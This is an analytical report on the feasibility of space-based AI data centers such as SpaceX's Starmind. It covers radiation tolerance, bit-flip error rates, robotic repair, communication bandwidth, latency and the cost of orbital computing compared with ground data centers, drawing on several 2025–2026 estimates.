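As part of Project Suncatcher, Google tested how much radiation its AI chip, the TPU, can withstand. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes how Google's engineers put a working TPU in a 67-megaelectronvolt proton beam at a laboratory in Davis, California. The beam covered the whole package, including the stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. According to Forethought, the memory first behaved irregularly at a dose of 2 krad, but nothing failed permanently up to 15 krad. Nvidia GPUs that NASA tested survived 6 krad.

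At 550 kilometers behind thick shielding, a chip would therefore get less than half the dose at which the memory first showed problems. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimeter shell of shielding at $500 per kilogram would cost about $200,000, little compared with the satellite's $9 million of chips.

The upper part of Starmind's permitted range, which ends at 1,002 kilometers, is riskier. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometers to reach their limits within one or two years, even with shielding. Turyshev's figures rise less steeply with altitude and imply that most chips at 1,000 kilometers would stay close to or below 15 krad for five years. If Forethought is right, SpaceX has to choose between the higher orbits, which have few eclipses, and the lower ones, where chips last longer.

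Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, rules out radiation-resistant chips as a practical alternative because they are expensive, slower, and several generations behind ordinary chips.

### Bit flips

A single particle can also flip a bit in memory without damaging anything. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let the memory repair nearly all of these errors. Uncorrectable errors usually force the computer to restart its work from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

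In Google's beam test, the memory had one uncorrectable error for every 44 rad, averaged over 203 errors. At 150 rad a year, the dose Google expects in orbit, each chip would have about 3.4 such errors a year. Forethought estimates only 0.01 to 0.1 per GPU per year. Google's figure deserves more weight because it is based on a measurement, although a beam of protons at one energy only approximates the radiation in orbit.

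The disagreement matters for large training runs, in which thousands of chips have to work in sync. At 3.4 errors per chip a year, a cluster the size of Meta's would have an error every nine minutes, compared with one hardware failure every three hours on the ground. At Forethought's upper estimate of 0.1, it would have one about every five hours, which would make little difference. At either rate, errors are less of a problem for answering users' requests, because each request is short and the model can be reloaded.

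Turyshev gives a formula for the share of working time lost to such errors:

share lost = time to save ÷ time between saves + error rate × (recovery time + half the time between saves)

If each of a Starmind satellite's 72 GPUs has 3.4 errors a year, the satellite has an error about every 36 hours. If it saves its work every hour, and takes one minute to save and ten minutes to recover from an error, it loses about 3.5 percent of its time to saving, recovering and repeating lost work. Saving more often would reduce the work repeated after each error but increase the time spent saving.

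Errors that nobody notices are worse than crashes. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small AI accelerator without special protection classified images in a proton beam. The accelerator sometimes stopped working and sometimes gave wrong answers without warning. All nine fault episodes began when a wide beam hit the memory and other circuits on the board as well as the main chip, and none began when a narrow beam hit only the main chip. That chip is tiny compared with a GPU, but the result suggests that protecting the processor alone is not enough.

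*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of defense, including checking memory regularly, running critical calculations twice, and testing outputs for plausibility. A satellite could apply more of them in regions with more radiation. All of them take some computing time away from paying work.

### Hardware that has already flown

Several AI computers have reached orbit. Starcloud, a US startup, launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 in 2025, and *Clockwork* (2026) cites it as a sign that data center chips are moving into space. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* mentions Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Spaceborne Computer-2, which has run AI experiments on the International Space Station since 2021, and China's Three-Body Computing Constellation. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from the University of Virginia,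 describes the Chinese project as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy, so it may not need to be cheap.

None of these sources gives a failure rate. The flights show that such chips can work in orbit, but one H100 provides almost no evidence of how many fail each year. By the same rule as for satellites, showing that fewer than 9 percent of GPUs fail each year would take about 33 GPU-years without a failure. A single Starmind satellite with 72 GPUs would accumulate that many GPU-years in under six months, so estimates of chip failure should improve quickly after the first launch.

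Van Berkel describes Google's plan as 81 satellites flying at an altitude of 650 kilometers, all within a kilometer of the group's center. The published evidence for Google's chips comes from the beam tests.

### Solar panels and debris

Radiation also degrades solar cells. Space-grade cells on China's Gaofen-3 satellite lost about 0.18 percent of their output a year, far less than the 8 percent Forethought assumes for silicon cells. Forethought therefore oversizes the array by about 52 percent at launch to keep every chip running for five years.

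Much of that extra array may be unnecessary, because after five years the panels would produce 66 percent of their original output and only 62 percent of the chips would still need power. An operator who let both decline together could save about 6 of the 17.6 kilograms of Starlink-type array per kilowatt of electricity. Forethought mentions this possibility but does not include it in its cost estimate.

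Debris has so far been a minor cause of failure. Forethought reports no confirmed loss to debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation, which suggests a rate below about 0.01 percent a year. A Starmind satellite would have around 800 square meters of solar panels, compared with 25 to 100 on earlier Starlink satellites. If the risk grows in proportion to panel area, it would be well under half a percent a year.

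However, that record comes from a time when orbits were much less crowded. Starlink satellites already make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year, or 35 to 40 each. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite does not depend on how many data centers are in orbit, but this can hold only if nearly all of them keep maneuvering successfully. One large collision in a crowded orbit could endanger thousands of satellites.

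Other events can also affect many satellites at once. A solar storm in February 2022 destroyed 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites by thickening the upper atmosphere, although they were at 210 kilometers, far below their working orbit. A faulty software update could disable a whole fleet, so Turyshev recommends updating a few satellites first and waiting before updating the rest.

### Replacing computers with robots

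Turyshev expects operators to replace the computers every three to five years because newer chips do more work with the same power. The rest of a satellite could last 10 to 15 years. Replacing a whole 5-ton, 100-kilowatt satellite every four years means launching 12.5 tons per megawatt each year, compared with 1.25 tons if operators replace only the computers.

His August paper therefore proposes satellites made of parts that robots can replace. The smallest are 5-kilowatt computer modules that weigh 20 to 35 kilograms each, and it takes 200 of them to reach a megawatt. Pumps, batteries, power converters, and sections of the radiator and solar array form larger units. A fixed machine, like the automatic tool changers in factories, would swap the computer modules, and robotic arms would handle the heavier parts.

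Before a swap, the satellite moves the module's work elsewhere, cuts the power and coolant, and drains the stored electricity, which could damage a robot's hand. The robot grips the module before unlatching it, inserts a spare and tests the connections. Turyshev estimates 393 to 419 swaps per megawatt each year:

| Part | Swaps after failures | Planned swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Computer modules | 24 | 50 |
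| Storage modules | 21 | 140 |
| Optical links and switches | 13 | 70–75 |
| Everything else | 12 | 63–84 |

Turyshev's failure numbers are planning assumptions. Storage modules account for about 40 percent of the swaps, although each weighs only 1.5 kilograms. An operator that kept old storage could avoid about a third of the swaps, but these swaps are quick and take up only 10 to 13 percent of the robots' working time.

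The swaps in each megawatt would keep one robot busy for only about a fifth of the year, but three or four robots would still be needed, partly because robots also break. If robots complete 99 percent of swaps without outside help, a one-gigawatt system would have 4,000 unfinished swaps a year, or 400 if they complete 99.9 percent.

Robots have already replaced batteries and cameras on the International Space Station, and commercial spacecraft have docked with aging satellites to extend their lives. But operators on the ground controlled the station's robot, and none of these missions came close to hundreds of replacements a year.

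Starmind may also be poorly suited to repair. Turyshev's robots serve ten satellites that work as a group, whereas SpaceX's satellites would occupy many separate orbits. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns that a widely scattered constellation isn't necessarily a single market that can be serviced cheaply. In its example, a repair visit costs about $1 million and saves an $8 million replacement. The same visit would barely pay for itself if it saved only the body of a Starmind satellite, which has to cost less than $1.5 million to compete with computing on the ground.

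### Why astronauts do not pay

Astronauts could handle jams, leaks and other unexpected problems that a robot can't. But a permanent crew of four to six technicians would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, according to Turyshev's August paper, as reported in *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026). The crew would need living quarters, food, medical care, radiation protection and a way home available at all times.

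Turyshev weighs that cost against the outages a crew would prevent. In his central case, the crew costs $800 million a year and raises the share of the system that is working by one percentage point. If a megawatt-year of computing is worth $100 million, that increase is worth $1 million per megawatt each year. Other savings of $500,000 per megawatt bring the yearly benefit to $1.5 million per megawatt, so the crew pays for itself above 533 megawatts.

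The $100 million is about nine times the $11.2 million that a megawatt-year costs in the ground example. At the lower figure, the threshold rises to about 1,300 megawatts, and an occasional $200 million repair mission would have to restore about 71 megawatts three months early to be worthwhile, compared with 8 megawatts in Turyshev's calculation. Either way, a crew makes sense only for a system far larger than anything in orbit today, and robots would still do the routine work.

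### Why swapping modules saves so little money

Turyshev's final paper in the series compares the cost of these options. Replacing modules instead of whole satellites cuts cargo by 43 percent but lowers the cost of each completed calculation by only 10 percent, according to *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026).

The difference arises because the chips are light and expensive, and the operator has to buy new ones in either case. At the ground prices used earlier, the computing equipment costs about $32,300 per kilowatt. If the rest of the satellite costs the budgeted $9,900 per kilowatt, a satellite and its complete replacement cost $84,400 per kilowatt. Keeping the first satellite and replacing only its computers saves at most $9,900 of that, or 12 percent, before paying for robots, spare parts and deliveries. Cheaper rockets and satellites would shrink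 the saving further.

Replacing only the accelerators (the AI chips themselves) is worse still, because the old memory and networking can't supply data fast enough to keep the new chips busy. Output is 17 percent lower than after a complete computer replacement and each calculation costs 15 percent more, so total spending is only about 5 percent lower (0.83 × 1.15 ≈ 0.95).

### Replacement cargo for one gigawatt

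Tomaswick reports that a one-gigawatt system would need 320,000 new computer modules and 12,000 tons of cargo a year. In August, Turyshev estimated 5,300 to 9,000 tons, with a central case of 6,600. The estimate covers failed parts, planned replacements, lost satellites, fuel and packaging.

The 12,000 tons could be the cargo for replacing whole satellites, which the August paper estimates at 12,500 tons. A 43 percent cut would bring it to about 6,800 tons, very close to the August central case. But Tomaswick connects the 12,000 tons with the modules. If he is right, the final paper assumes much heavier cargo, averaging 37.5 kilograms per module. The modules can hardly all be 5-kilowatt computers, because a gigawatt of capacity has only 200,000 of those, and they are replaced every four years. The number of modules is closer to the August paper's total of at least 323,000 planned swaps of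 all kinds.

At 100 tons per flight, delivering 6,600 tons a year would take 66 Starship flights, and 12,000 tons would take 120. Maintaining one gigawatt could use most of the 145 flights a year that Forethought gives as the current US limit. Even at a launch cost of $93 per kilogram, delivering the parts would cost about $610 to $1,120 a year for each kilowatt, compared with the $823 of electricity that orbit saves.

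### The case for disposable satellites

Musk does not plan to repair the satellites. Van Berkel quotes his October 2025 claim that AI satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Forethought also assumes that operators discard the whole satellite after five years, because solar cells that last 15 years are a waste of money when the chips are outdated after five. Simple satellites are easier to mass-produce, and each replacement has newer panels and radiators as well as newer chips.

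The cargo comparison also depends on Turyshev's assumption that a disposable satellite weighs 50 kilograms per kilowatt and lasts only four years. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and five years, replacing whole satellites takes 8 tons of cargo per megawatt each year, not much more than the 6.6 tons for the repairable system. Musk's claim assumed 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would reduce the cargo to 2 tons with the same five-year life. Turyshev acknowledges that much lighter satellites would change his result, and he considers disposable ones reasonable for early demonstrations.

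The 10 percent saving from swapping modules is therefore a weak reason to build robots that nobody has tested at this scale. For a company that makes its own satellites and rockets, disposable satellites look like the more sensible way to start.

The satellites' biggest disadvantage may be the pollution they cause when they burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA in which 10,000 tons of satellites burn up each year. In the simulation, the resulting aluminum oxide particles changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C and affected the ozone hole. If satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt and last five years, 8,000 tons would burn up each year for every gigawatt of capacity. For a full Starmind constellation, the total would be 1.2 million tons a year, 120 times the amount in the simulation.

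### Running older chips for longer

An operator could also postpone replacement. To account for ageing, Turyshev adds the chips' yearly loss of competitiveness to the loss rate in his penalty. If chips on the ground improve by 20 percent and 10 percent of satellites fail each year, the five-year penalty rises from 1.27 to 1.93. This overstates orbit's disadvantage, because a ground operator who keeps the same chips for five years falls behind just as fast. Chips in orbit fall further behind only because of the months between buying them and switching them on.

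Old chips can still do useful work, and Tomaswick notes that companies don't have to train every model on the newest hardware. Once a satellite is in orbit, its electricity is free, so the operator should keep it running as long as its output is worth more than the cost of controlling it. At the control costs that Nishball and colleagues expect by the mid-2030s, the output would have to be worth more than about $690 a year per kilowatt.

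If chips improve by 20 percent a year and 9 percent of the GPUs fail, each kilowatt of a satellite's original capacity would still do about $2,200 worth of work in its sixth year, valued at the cost of new computing on the ground. Keeping the satellite running would clearly pay. If chips improve by 40 percent a year, which is closer to Forethought's estimate of five to ten times more work per watt every few years, the same output would be worth only about $740. The satellite would then barely cover its running costs, and SpaceX would have had to give it thrusters that outlast the five-year design life of Starlink's thrusters.

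## Data links and the kinds of AI work that orbit can do

A satellite earns money only while data can reach its computers and the results can get back. If the link to the ground carries half the data a job needs, the chips sit idle half the time and each useful kilowatt-year costs twice as much. This idle time adds to the time lost to failures.

### Bits per joule

Turyshev compares jobs by their communication intensity, the number of bits that cross between orbit and the ground for each joule of energy the computers use:

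communication intensity = bits sent up and down ÷ energy used by the computers

A one-megawatt satellite uses a million joules a second, so a job with an intensity of 1,000 bits per joule needs a link of 1 gigabit per second. Traffic between satellites and data already stored in orbit, such as a copy of the model, don't count toward this figure.

The link sets a ceiling on the intensity:

highest intensity = average link rate ÷ (IT power × share of time the computers are working)

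The average rate is much lower than the peak rate. Laser links from low orbit have reached peaks of 100 to 200 gigabits per second in demonstrations, but a satellite can use such a link only when it is above a ground station with a clear sky. Turyshev assumes that a station is in view 20 percent of the time and that pointing, reconnecting and error correction leave 70 percent of the peak rate. If each of four stations has clear skies half the time, at least one is clear about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The average for a 200-gigabit link is then:

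200 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.94 ≈ 26 gigabits per second

A 100-gigabit link averages 13 gigabits per second. Adding stations soon stops helping because the satellite is still out of view most of the time. The faster link averages 14 gigabits per second with one station and 28 with eight. Neighboring stations also tend to be cloudy at the same time. Under Turyshev's correction for this, a moderate correlation of 0.3 makes four stations equivalent to about two with independent weather, and lowers the average to about 21 gigabits per second.

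These averages assume that a satellite never has to wait while a station serves another satellite. If 50 satellites need a station at once and each of the four stations can serve only one, the average falls to 8 percent of 26 gigabits per second, or about 2.1 gigabits per second. That is close to the data budget in Turyshev's final paper, which Tomaswick gives as 2 gigabits per second for each megawatt of computing.

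### What the link costs

Turyshev estimates that an optical ground station costs $5 million to $50 million to build, plus 5 to 15 percent of that each year to run. In the best case, a station with one telescope always has a satellite overhead and averages 70 gigabits per second, allowing for clouds. It could then serve 35 megawatts of computing at 2 gigabits per second per megawatt. Building the station would cost about $140 to $1,430 per kilowatt of computing, or up to 14 percent of the $9,900 per kilowatt that an operator can spend on everything except the computing equipment.

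An operator can also pay another company to relay its data. A kilowatt of computing that uses its full data budget moves about 7,900 gigabytes a year, so each cent per gigabyte in the relay price adds $79 to the annual bill. At a little over 10 cents per gigabyte, relaying the data would cost as much as the $823 that the satellite saves on electricity.

### Answering text prompts

Text takes up little of the data budget. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that each token takes 0.213 joules, so one megawatt is enough to read or write about 4.7 million tokens a second. If a token averages four characters, or 32 bits, that comes to 150 megabits per second, less than a tenth of the budget.

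The bandwidth needed depends more on how the operator packages the text than on the text itself. Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it. If every token were sent separately with 100 bytes of addressing and formatting, the same megawatt would need 3.9 gigabits per second, nearly twice the budget. Sending ten tokens at a time would reduce that to about 0.5 gigabits per second.

More efficient chips will need more bandwidth because they produce more tokens from the same electricity. Forethought expects chips to do five to ten times more work per watt every few years. One such improvement would raise the bandwidth needed for the text alone to between 0.75 and 1.5 gigabits per second per megawatt.

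Tomaswick concludes that limited bandwidth will keep orbital data centers from serving cloud users anytime soon unless ground stations improve dramatically. That seems too pessimistic for text, but it may be right for services that exchange video or large files.

### Sending a checkpoint to Earth

Long training runs regularly save checkpoints in case of a fault. According to Tomaswick, a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is about a terabyte, and sending one down every hour would take 149 gigabits per minute. That is about 2.5 gigabits per second, or 1.24 times the budget. Tomaswick mistakenly puts it at more than seven times.

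Both figures probably describe the same checkpoint sent at different speeds. At 16 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint would be 1.12 terabytes, or 8,960 gigabits. Sending it over the full hour requires 149 gigabits per minute, while sending it in ten minutes requires 14.9 gigabits per second, about seven and a half times the budget.

| Work done by one megawatt | Gigabits per second | Share of the 2-gigabit budget |
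|---|---|---|
| Text, 32 bits per token | 0.15 | 8% |
| Text, each token sent separately | 3.9 | 195% |
| Hourly checkpoint, sent over the full hour | 2.5 | 124% |
| Hourly checkpoint, sent in ten minutes | 14.9 | 747% |
| One checkpoint a day, sent over 24 hours | 0.10 | 5% |

Sending checkpoints to Earth is a smaller obstacle to training in orbit than the press coverage suggests. A checkpoint's size depends on the model, not the number of chips, so a ten-megawatt cluster training the same model would have ten times the data budget for a checkpoint of the same size. The operator could also store the hourly copies on other satellites and send one to Earth each day. The finished model, at 2 bytes per parameter, is smaller than a checkpoint and would take less than ten minutes to send at 2 gigabits per second.

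The training data has to be sent to orbit first, and Turyshev warns that this can become the main obstacle. Text should be manageable, since a collection of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes and would take less than three days to upload at 2 gigabits per second. Video collections can be far larger.

### Delay

The dawn-dusk orbit suits solar panels, but it can put the satellites a quarter of the way around the globe from users for whom it is noon or midnight. In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) calculate the round-trip time of a signal to a satellite at 650 kilometers. Through a network like Starlink, it is about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and 80 milliseconds for one 10,000 kilometers away. The 10,000-kilometer case takes 150 milliseconds through a ground station and optical fiber. A relay satellite in geostationary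 orbit, which is much higher, raises the delay to about 520 milliseconds for all users. Queues and processing add to all these figures.

Someone chatting with a model would hardly notice a delay of 80 milliseconds. AI agents are more sensitive to delay because they often call a tool and wait for the result before deciding what to do next. An agent that made 1,000 calls to computers on Earth would spend 80 seconds waiting for signals. That is little in a task lasting hours, but a robot that needs constant instructions couldn't tolerate a delay at every step. Troch and colleagues suggest keeping frequently used tools in orbit next to the model. They also point out that a coding agent may repeatedly exchange files and test results with Earth, which takes up link capacity even when the delay is harmless.

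### Splitting a model between satellites

The simplest arrangement is to put a complete model on each satellite, so that the data links carry only prompts and answers. Van Berkel considers this a reasonable goal and finds inference (running a finished model) in orbit promising if it is met. Serving a very large model to many users may still take several satellites.

Ground data centers often divide inference between machines. A model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache for each. Processing the prompt mostly needs fast processors, while generating the answer mostly needs fast memory, so using separate machines for the two steps can be more efficient. The first machine has to send the cache to the second once per request.

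This also works between satellites if the links are fast. For a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt is 12.6 gigabytes. Sending it takes about a second at 100 gigabits per second and an eighth of a second at 800. Troch and colleagues find that the transfer makes up 24 to 31 percent of a user's wait for the first token on the slower link and 4 to 6 percent on the faster one. A distance of 1,000 kilometers adds 3.3 milliseconds. However, the 800-gigabit-per-second rate comes from an early Google demonstration, and Troch and colleagues acknowledge that sustaining it over long distances may be unrealistic.

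Distance becomes the main problem when satellites divide the model itself. A language model processes each token through dozens of layers. In many large models, each layer has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a set of smaller networks called experts, of which each token uses only a few. If attention runs on one satellite and the experts on another, the data must make a round trip for every layer. Qwen3 has 94 such layers, so at a distance of 100 kilometers the travel time for one token is:

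94 × 200 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 63 milliseconds

That limits each user to about 16 tokens a second, however fast the link is. For 100 tokens a second, with a tenth of the time reserved for communication, the satellites have to be within 1 to 3 kilometers of each other, and for 1,000 tokens a second, within a few hundred meters.

Google's planned formation, with neighbors 100 to 300 meters apart, would be close enough, but satellites scattered over many orbits would be too far apart. Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tech to Space*, simulated a network of 200 satellites in 20 orbital planes and found an average delay of 63 milliseconds between any two of them, with a worst case of 122 milliseconds. A request could tolerate that delay if it crossed the network once, but the delay would be too long if every token required 94 crossings.

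*Satellite Intelligence* (2026) points out that when satellites work as a chain, the slowest one limits the whole chain, which stops when any of them runs out of power in the Earth's shadow.

### Why large training runs are harder

In a large training run, thousands of machines each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, they must average their corrections to keep the copies identical. Van Berkel considers training a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 racks on the ground or on 8,000 satellites of similar computing power, flying a few hundred meters apart. He compares how much data can pass between one half of the machines and the other in each case.

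On the ground, the answer is about 28,800 terabytes per second. Satellites arranged in a cube, each connected to six neighbors by 100-gigabit lasers, could exchange only 10 terabytes per second. Van Berkel assumes 6 calculations per parameter for each token and 12 bytes of data per parameter for each averaging step. With a million tokens in each step, the machines therefore do:

6 × 1,000,000 ÷ 12 = 500,000 calculations per byte exchanged

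At 10 terabytes per second, the satellites can do at most 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. The ground cluster can do about 2 × 10²¹, or 400 times as many. If the satellites fly in a flat grid with four neighbors each, the ratio rises to about 1,800.

Van Berkel calls the model crude, and its result depends heavily on two assumptions that could change. Google envisions laser links of 10 terabits per second, a hundred times faster than the ones he uses, which would bring the cube to about a quarter of the ground cluster's speed. Processing more tokens between averaging steps would also reduce the traffic in proportion, although training may then work less well. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StarMind*, describe an approach in which satellites train separately and exchange updates through a nearby satellite. (Their StarMind is a research framework inspired by SpaceX's plan, not SpaceX's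 own design.)

Faster links don't remove the delay of passing data through many satellites in turn. Van Berkel considers it "not credible" that training the largest models in orbit will be cost-effective within two to three years, and optimistic to expect it even within ten. Smaller training jobs that fit on one satellite avoid the delay between satellites.

### Processing data gathered in space

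Turyshev divides orbital computing into three uses, each with its own cost test. He considers processing data gathered in space the strongest early case because the data is already there. A satellite that photographs the Earth can send down a map of fires or a list of ships instead of the pictures. Its owner compares the value of getting that information sooner, or of collecting more of it, with the cost of the extra mass and power, so the price of a data center on the ground hardly matters.

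*Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* simulates eight imaging satellites that take 2-gigabyte pictures. Processing each picture in orbit reduces it to a 20-megabyte result, a hundredth of the size. The typical wait for users on the ground falls less, from 22 minutes to 14, because the result still has to wait for a ground station. A geostationary relay would deliver more of the results within 15 minutes, but it would have to carry all the raw pictures and would soon run out of capacity if other missions shared it.

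Gong and colleagues find a bigger difference for radar images. In their model, the finished product is ready 146 minutes after recording ends if the data is processed on the ground, including 70 minutes of waiting for a ground station and 40 minutes of download. It is ready in 61 minutes if the radar satellite processes the data, and in 41 if the satellite sends the data to a better computer on another satellite. Processing on the radar satellite therefore saves about four-fifths as much time as using the better computer, and it doesn't require an orbital data center.

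This use is also too small to support a constellation like Starmind. The more demanding image task in *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* takes one Nvidia H100 GPU 3.4 seconds per picture, so an imaging satellite that takes 400 pictures a day needs about 23 minutes of GPU time daily. One satellite with 72 GPUs could process the pictures from more than 4,500 such satellites, even if its GPUs were no faster than an H100.

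It would not make sense to do the same task in orbit for pictures stored on Earth. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so keeping a megawatt of them in use would require sending up about 6,700 gigabits of pictures per second.

### Computing aboard communications satellites

Companies can also put computers on satellites they are launching anyway to carry internet traffic. Turyshev's examples of work for these computers include planning routes for data, storing popular files close to users and detecting attacks on the network. The communications business already pays for the satellite's body, pointing equipment, ground stations and control center, so the computers have to cover only the costs they add. The case for adding them fails if they require more antennas, more ground stations or much more power.

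In Turyshev's reference cluster of twenty 100-kilowatt satellites, the solar panels and radiators weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt, and everything else, including four satellites that handle traffic with the ground, adds 20. To match a ground cost of $10,000 per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost at most about $202 per kilogram. If a communications business shared the cluster and paid for half of the 20 kilograms, that limit would rise to about $254. Adding computers would still require more panels and radiators, so sharing helps most when the computers are a small addition to the satellite.

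### General computing for users on Earth

Computing for people and companies on the ground has to meet Turyshev's full cost condition, because being in orbit adds no value to the work and no other business pays for the satellite. He considers only a narrow group of jobs suitable, such as large simulations and film rendering, which need a lot of computing but little communication and can wait. His August paper on maintenance explicitly does not assume that such computing is competitive in orbit.

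Starmind belongs mainly in this category, because SpaceX wants to meet demand for AI computing that comes mostly from users on Earth. Turyshev considers interactive services that depend on users or storage on Earth poor candidates, but answering text prompts easily passes his own test for communication. This work is probably the most suitable large market for Starmind, since it needs little data transfer, tolerates the delay and can run on separate satellites.

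Starmind can use Starlink to reach the ground. Starlink's ground connections use radio, which clouds disrupt much less than they disrupt lasers, so Turyshev's averages for laser links don't apply to it directly. But Starlink's capacity is still limited. A full Starmind constellation, with 150 gigawatts of computing, would need about 22 terabits per second for plain text, or 300 if it used the whole data budget. Divided evenly among today's 11,000 or so Starlink satellites, that is 2 or 27 gigabits per second each.

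SpaceX would not have to pay a relay company for this capacity, but it could otherwise sell some of it to internet customers. Where Starlink is already busy, the lost sales are a cost of running Starmind.

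## What the full cost estimates find and why they differ

In the last of his four papers, Turyshev adds up the costs of chips, satellites, launches and replacements and compares the total with the cost of computing on Earth. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs 19 to 29 percent more than on Earth at current electricity prices, according to Tomaswick. The two cost the same only when electricity on the ground costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tomaswick considers $100 per kilogram optimistic even for Starship. He says a data center in California, where he puts the industrial price of electricity at 21 cents, would still be cheaper than one in orbit.

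### Checking the result against the electricity bill

The premium and the parity price together imply a total cost for the ground data center. Raising the price of electricity from 8 to 25 cents adds 17 cents to every kilowatt-hour. For one kilowatt running all year, that comes to:

8,760 hours × $0.17 ≈ $1,490 a year

Computing in orbit and on the ground cost the same when this extra bill equals the premium for orbit. A kilowatt of computing on the ground costs about $7,800 a year if $1,490 is 19 percent of that cost, and about $5,100 if it is 29 percent.

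These totals make sense only if Turyshev includes the chips. In the earlier worked example, everything except the computing equipment costs $2,640 a year per kilowatt. A premium of 19 to 29 percent on that amount would be only $500 to $770, and the price of electricity would have to rise by 5 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to cancel it.

The totals are still well below the $11,230 in the worked example, probably because Turyshev assumes cheaper chips. He assumes operators replace the computers every four years. If the building, electricity and interest rate match the worked example, even the $7,800 total covers only about $17,000 of computing equipment per kilowatt, half the price Nishball and colleagues use. That price is plausible, since Van Berkel puts the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt data center at $12 billion to $20 billion, or $12,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt.

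The price of chips therefore changes the percentage even when it doesn't affect the satellite. A gap of $1,490 a year is 29 percent of $5,100 but only 13 percent of $11,230.

A single parity price also can't apply to the whole range if the ground cost is fixed. With a ground cost of $7,800, a 19 percent premium disappears at 25 cents and a 29 percent premium at about 34 cents. The 25 cents that Tomaswick reports may apply to the cheaper end of the range.

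Launch costs account for much of the gap. At $100 per kilogram, launching replacement cargo would cost $660 a year per kilowatt using the tonnage in Turyshev's August paper, or $1,200 using the higher tonnage Tomaswick reports. Halving the launch price would close between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap, not counting savings on the original launch.

### Estimates from slightly cheaper to four times as expensive

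Other estimates cover a much wider range. The last column of the table gives the cost in orbit divided by the cost on the ground, so 1 means the two costs are equal.

| Estimate | Year | Launch price per kg | Mass per kilowatt | Lifetime | Includes chips? | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | 2026 | $1,400–1,800 | 29–37 kg (implied) | 5 years | Yes | 3.6, or 4.4 with failures |
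| BCG | 2026 | $1,500 | 20 kg (implied) | 4–4.5 years (implied) | Yes | 2.5–3 |
| Bain | 2026 | $600 | 23 kg (implied) | 5 years | Yes | 1.5 |
| Futurum Group | 2026 | — | — | — | No | 4.5 |
| BCG, realistic progress | 2031–36 | about $500 | 10 kg (implied) | — | Yes | 1.5–1.8 |
| BCG, aggressive progress | — | full Starship savings | — | — | Yes | 1.1–1.2 |
| Nishball and colleagues, base case | early 2030s | falling toward $250 | — | 10 years from 2032 | Yes | about 1.3 |
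| Bain | mid-2030s | $50–100 | — | 5 years | Yes | about 1 |
| Turyshev's final paper | — | $100 | 43 kg plus computers | 4 years for computers | Yes (implied) | 1.19–1.29 |
| Forethought | — | $100 | 35–44 kg (implied) | 5 years | Yes | 0.93 |

The mass in Turyshev's row comes from his paper on solar and nuclear power, which Tomaswick also covered. The final paper may use a different figure.

Nishball and colleagues compare the cost of housing the same 16 GPUs in a building and in a satellite. They find that the complete system costs $1.4 million on the ground and $4.1 million in orbit. With interest and running costs, each GPU costs $2.37 an hour on the ground and $8.64 in orbit.

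They then adjust for failures. In orbit, they add 20 percent spare GPUs because nobody can repair broken ones, and they assume radiation faults keep the equipment out of use 5 percent of the time. Together these raise the cost by 26 percent (1.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.26). On the ground, they add only 5 percent spares. The final cost is $10.91 an hour in orbit and $2.49 on the ground, or about $590 and $135 per billion tokens for DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese language model.

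BCG adds up 20 years of spending, during which an operator has to launch satellites several times. Launches cost $132 million to $150 million per megawatt, about a fifth of BCG's orbital total. Launching a megawatt once costs $30 million, so BCG appears to assume 4.4 to 5 launches per megawatt over the 20 years. That would fit satellites that last five or six years if the operator also launched about 30 percent more of them to cover failures.

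Bain compares the cost per kilowatt of a 100-megawatt constellation with that of a ground facility of the same size.

All three firms make money from interest in orbital data centers. SemiAnalysis sells its *Space Datacenter TCO Model* to investors and engineering teams, separately from its newsletter. BCG and Bain advise companies on where to invest. Clients have more reason to pay for advice if orbital data centers are expected to be viable in ten years than if they are never expected to be, so the firms' forecasts deserve more suspicion than their figures for today, which are unfavorable to SpaceX.

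### Why the estimates for today disagree

Bain and BCG both assume launches on today's rockets, but Bain uses a launch cost of $600 per kilogram and BCG uses $1,500. Bain calls $600 the current cost of launching on Falcon 9. That figure is less than a fifth of the list price, so it must be an estimate of what SpaceX itself spends.

Bain's premium for orbit is modest in large part because it assumes a lower launch price than BCG. Bain expects one gigawatt to need about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of 23 tons each, or 23 kilograms per kilowatt. Launch then costs $13,800 per kilowatt at Bain's price and $34,500 at BCG's. At the prices Nishball and colleagues use, a ground data center costs about $44,900 per kilowatt including chips, so Bain's 50 percent premium puts orbit at about $67,300. With BCG's launch price, the total rises to $88,000, nearly twice the ground cost.

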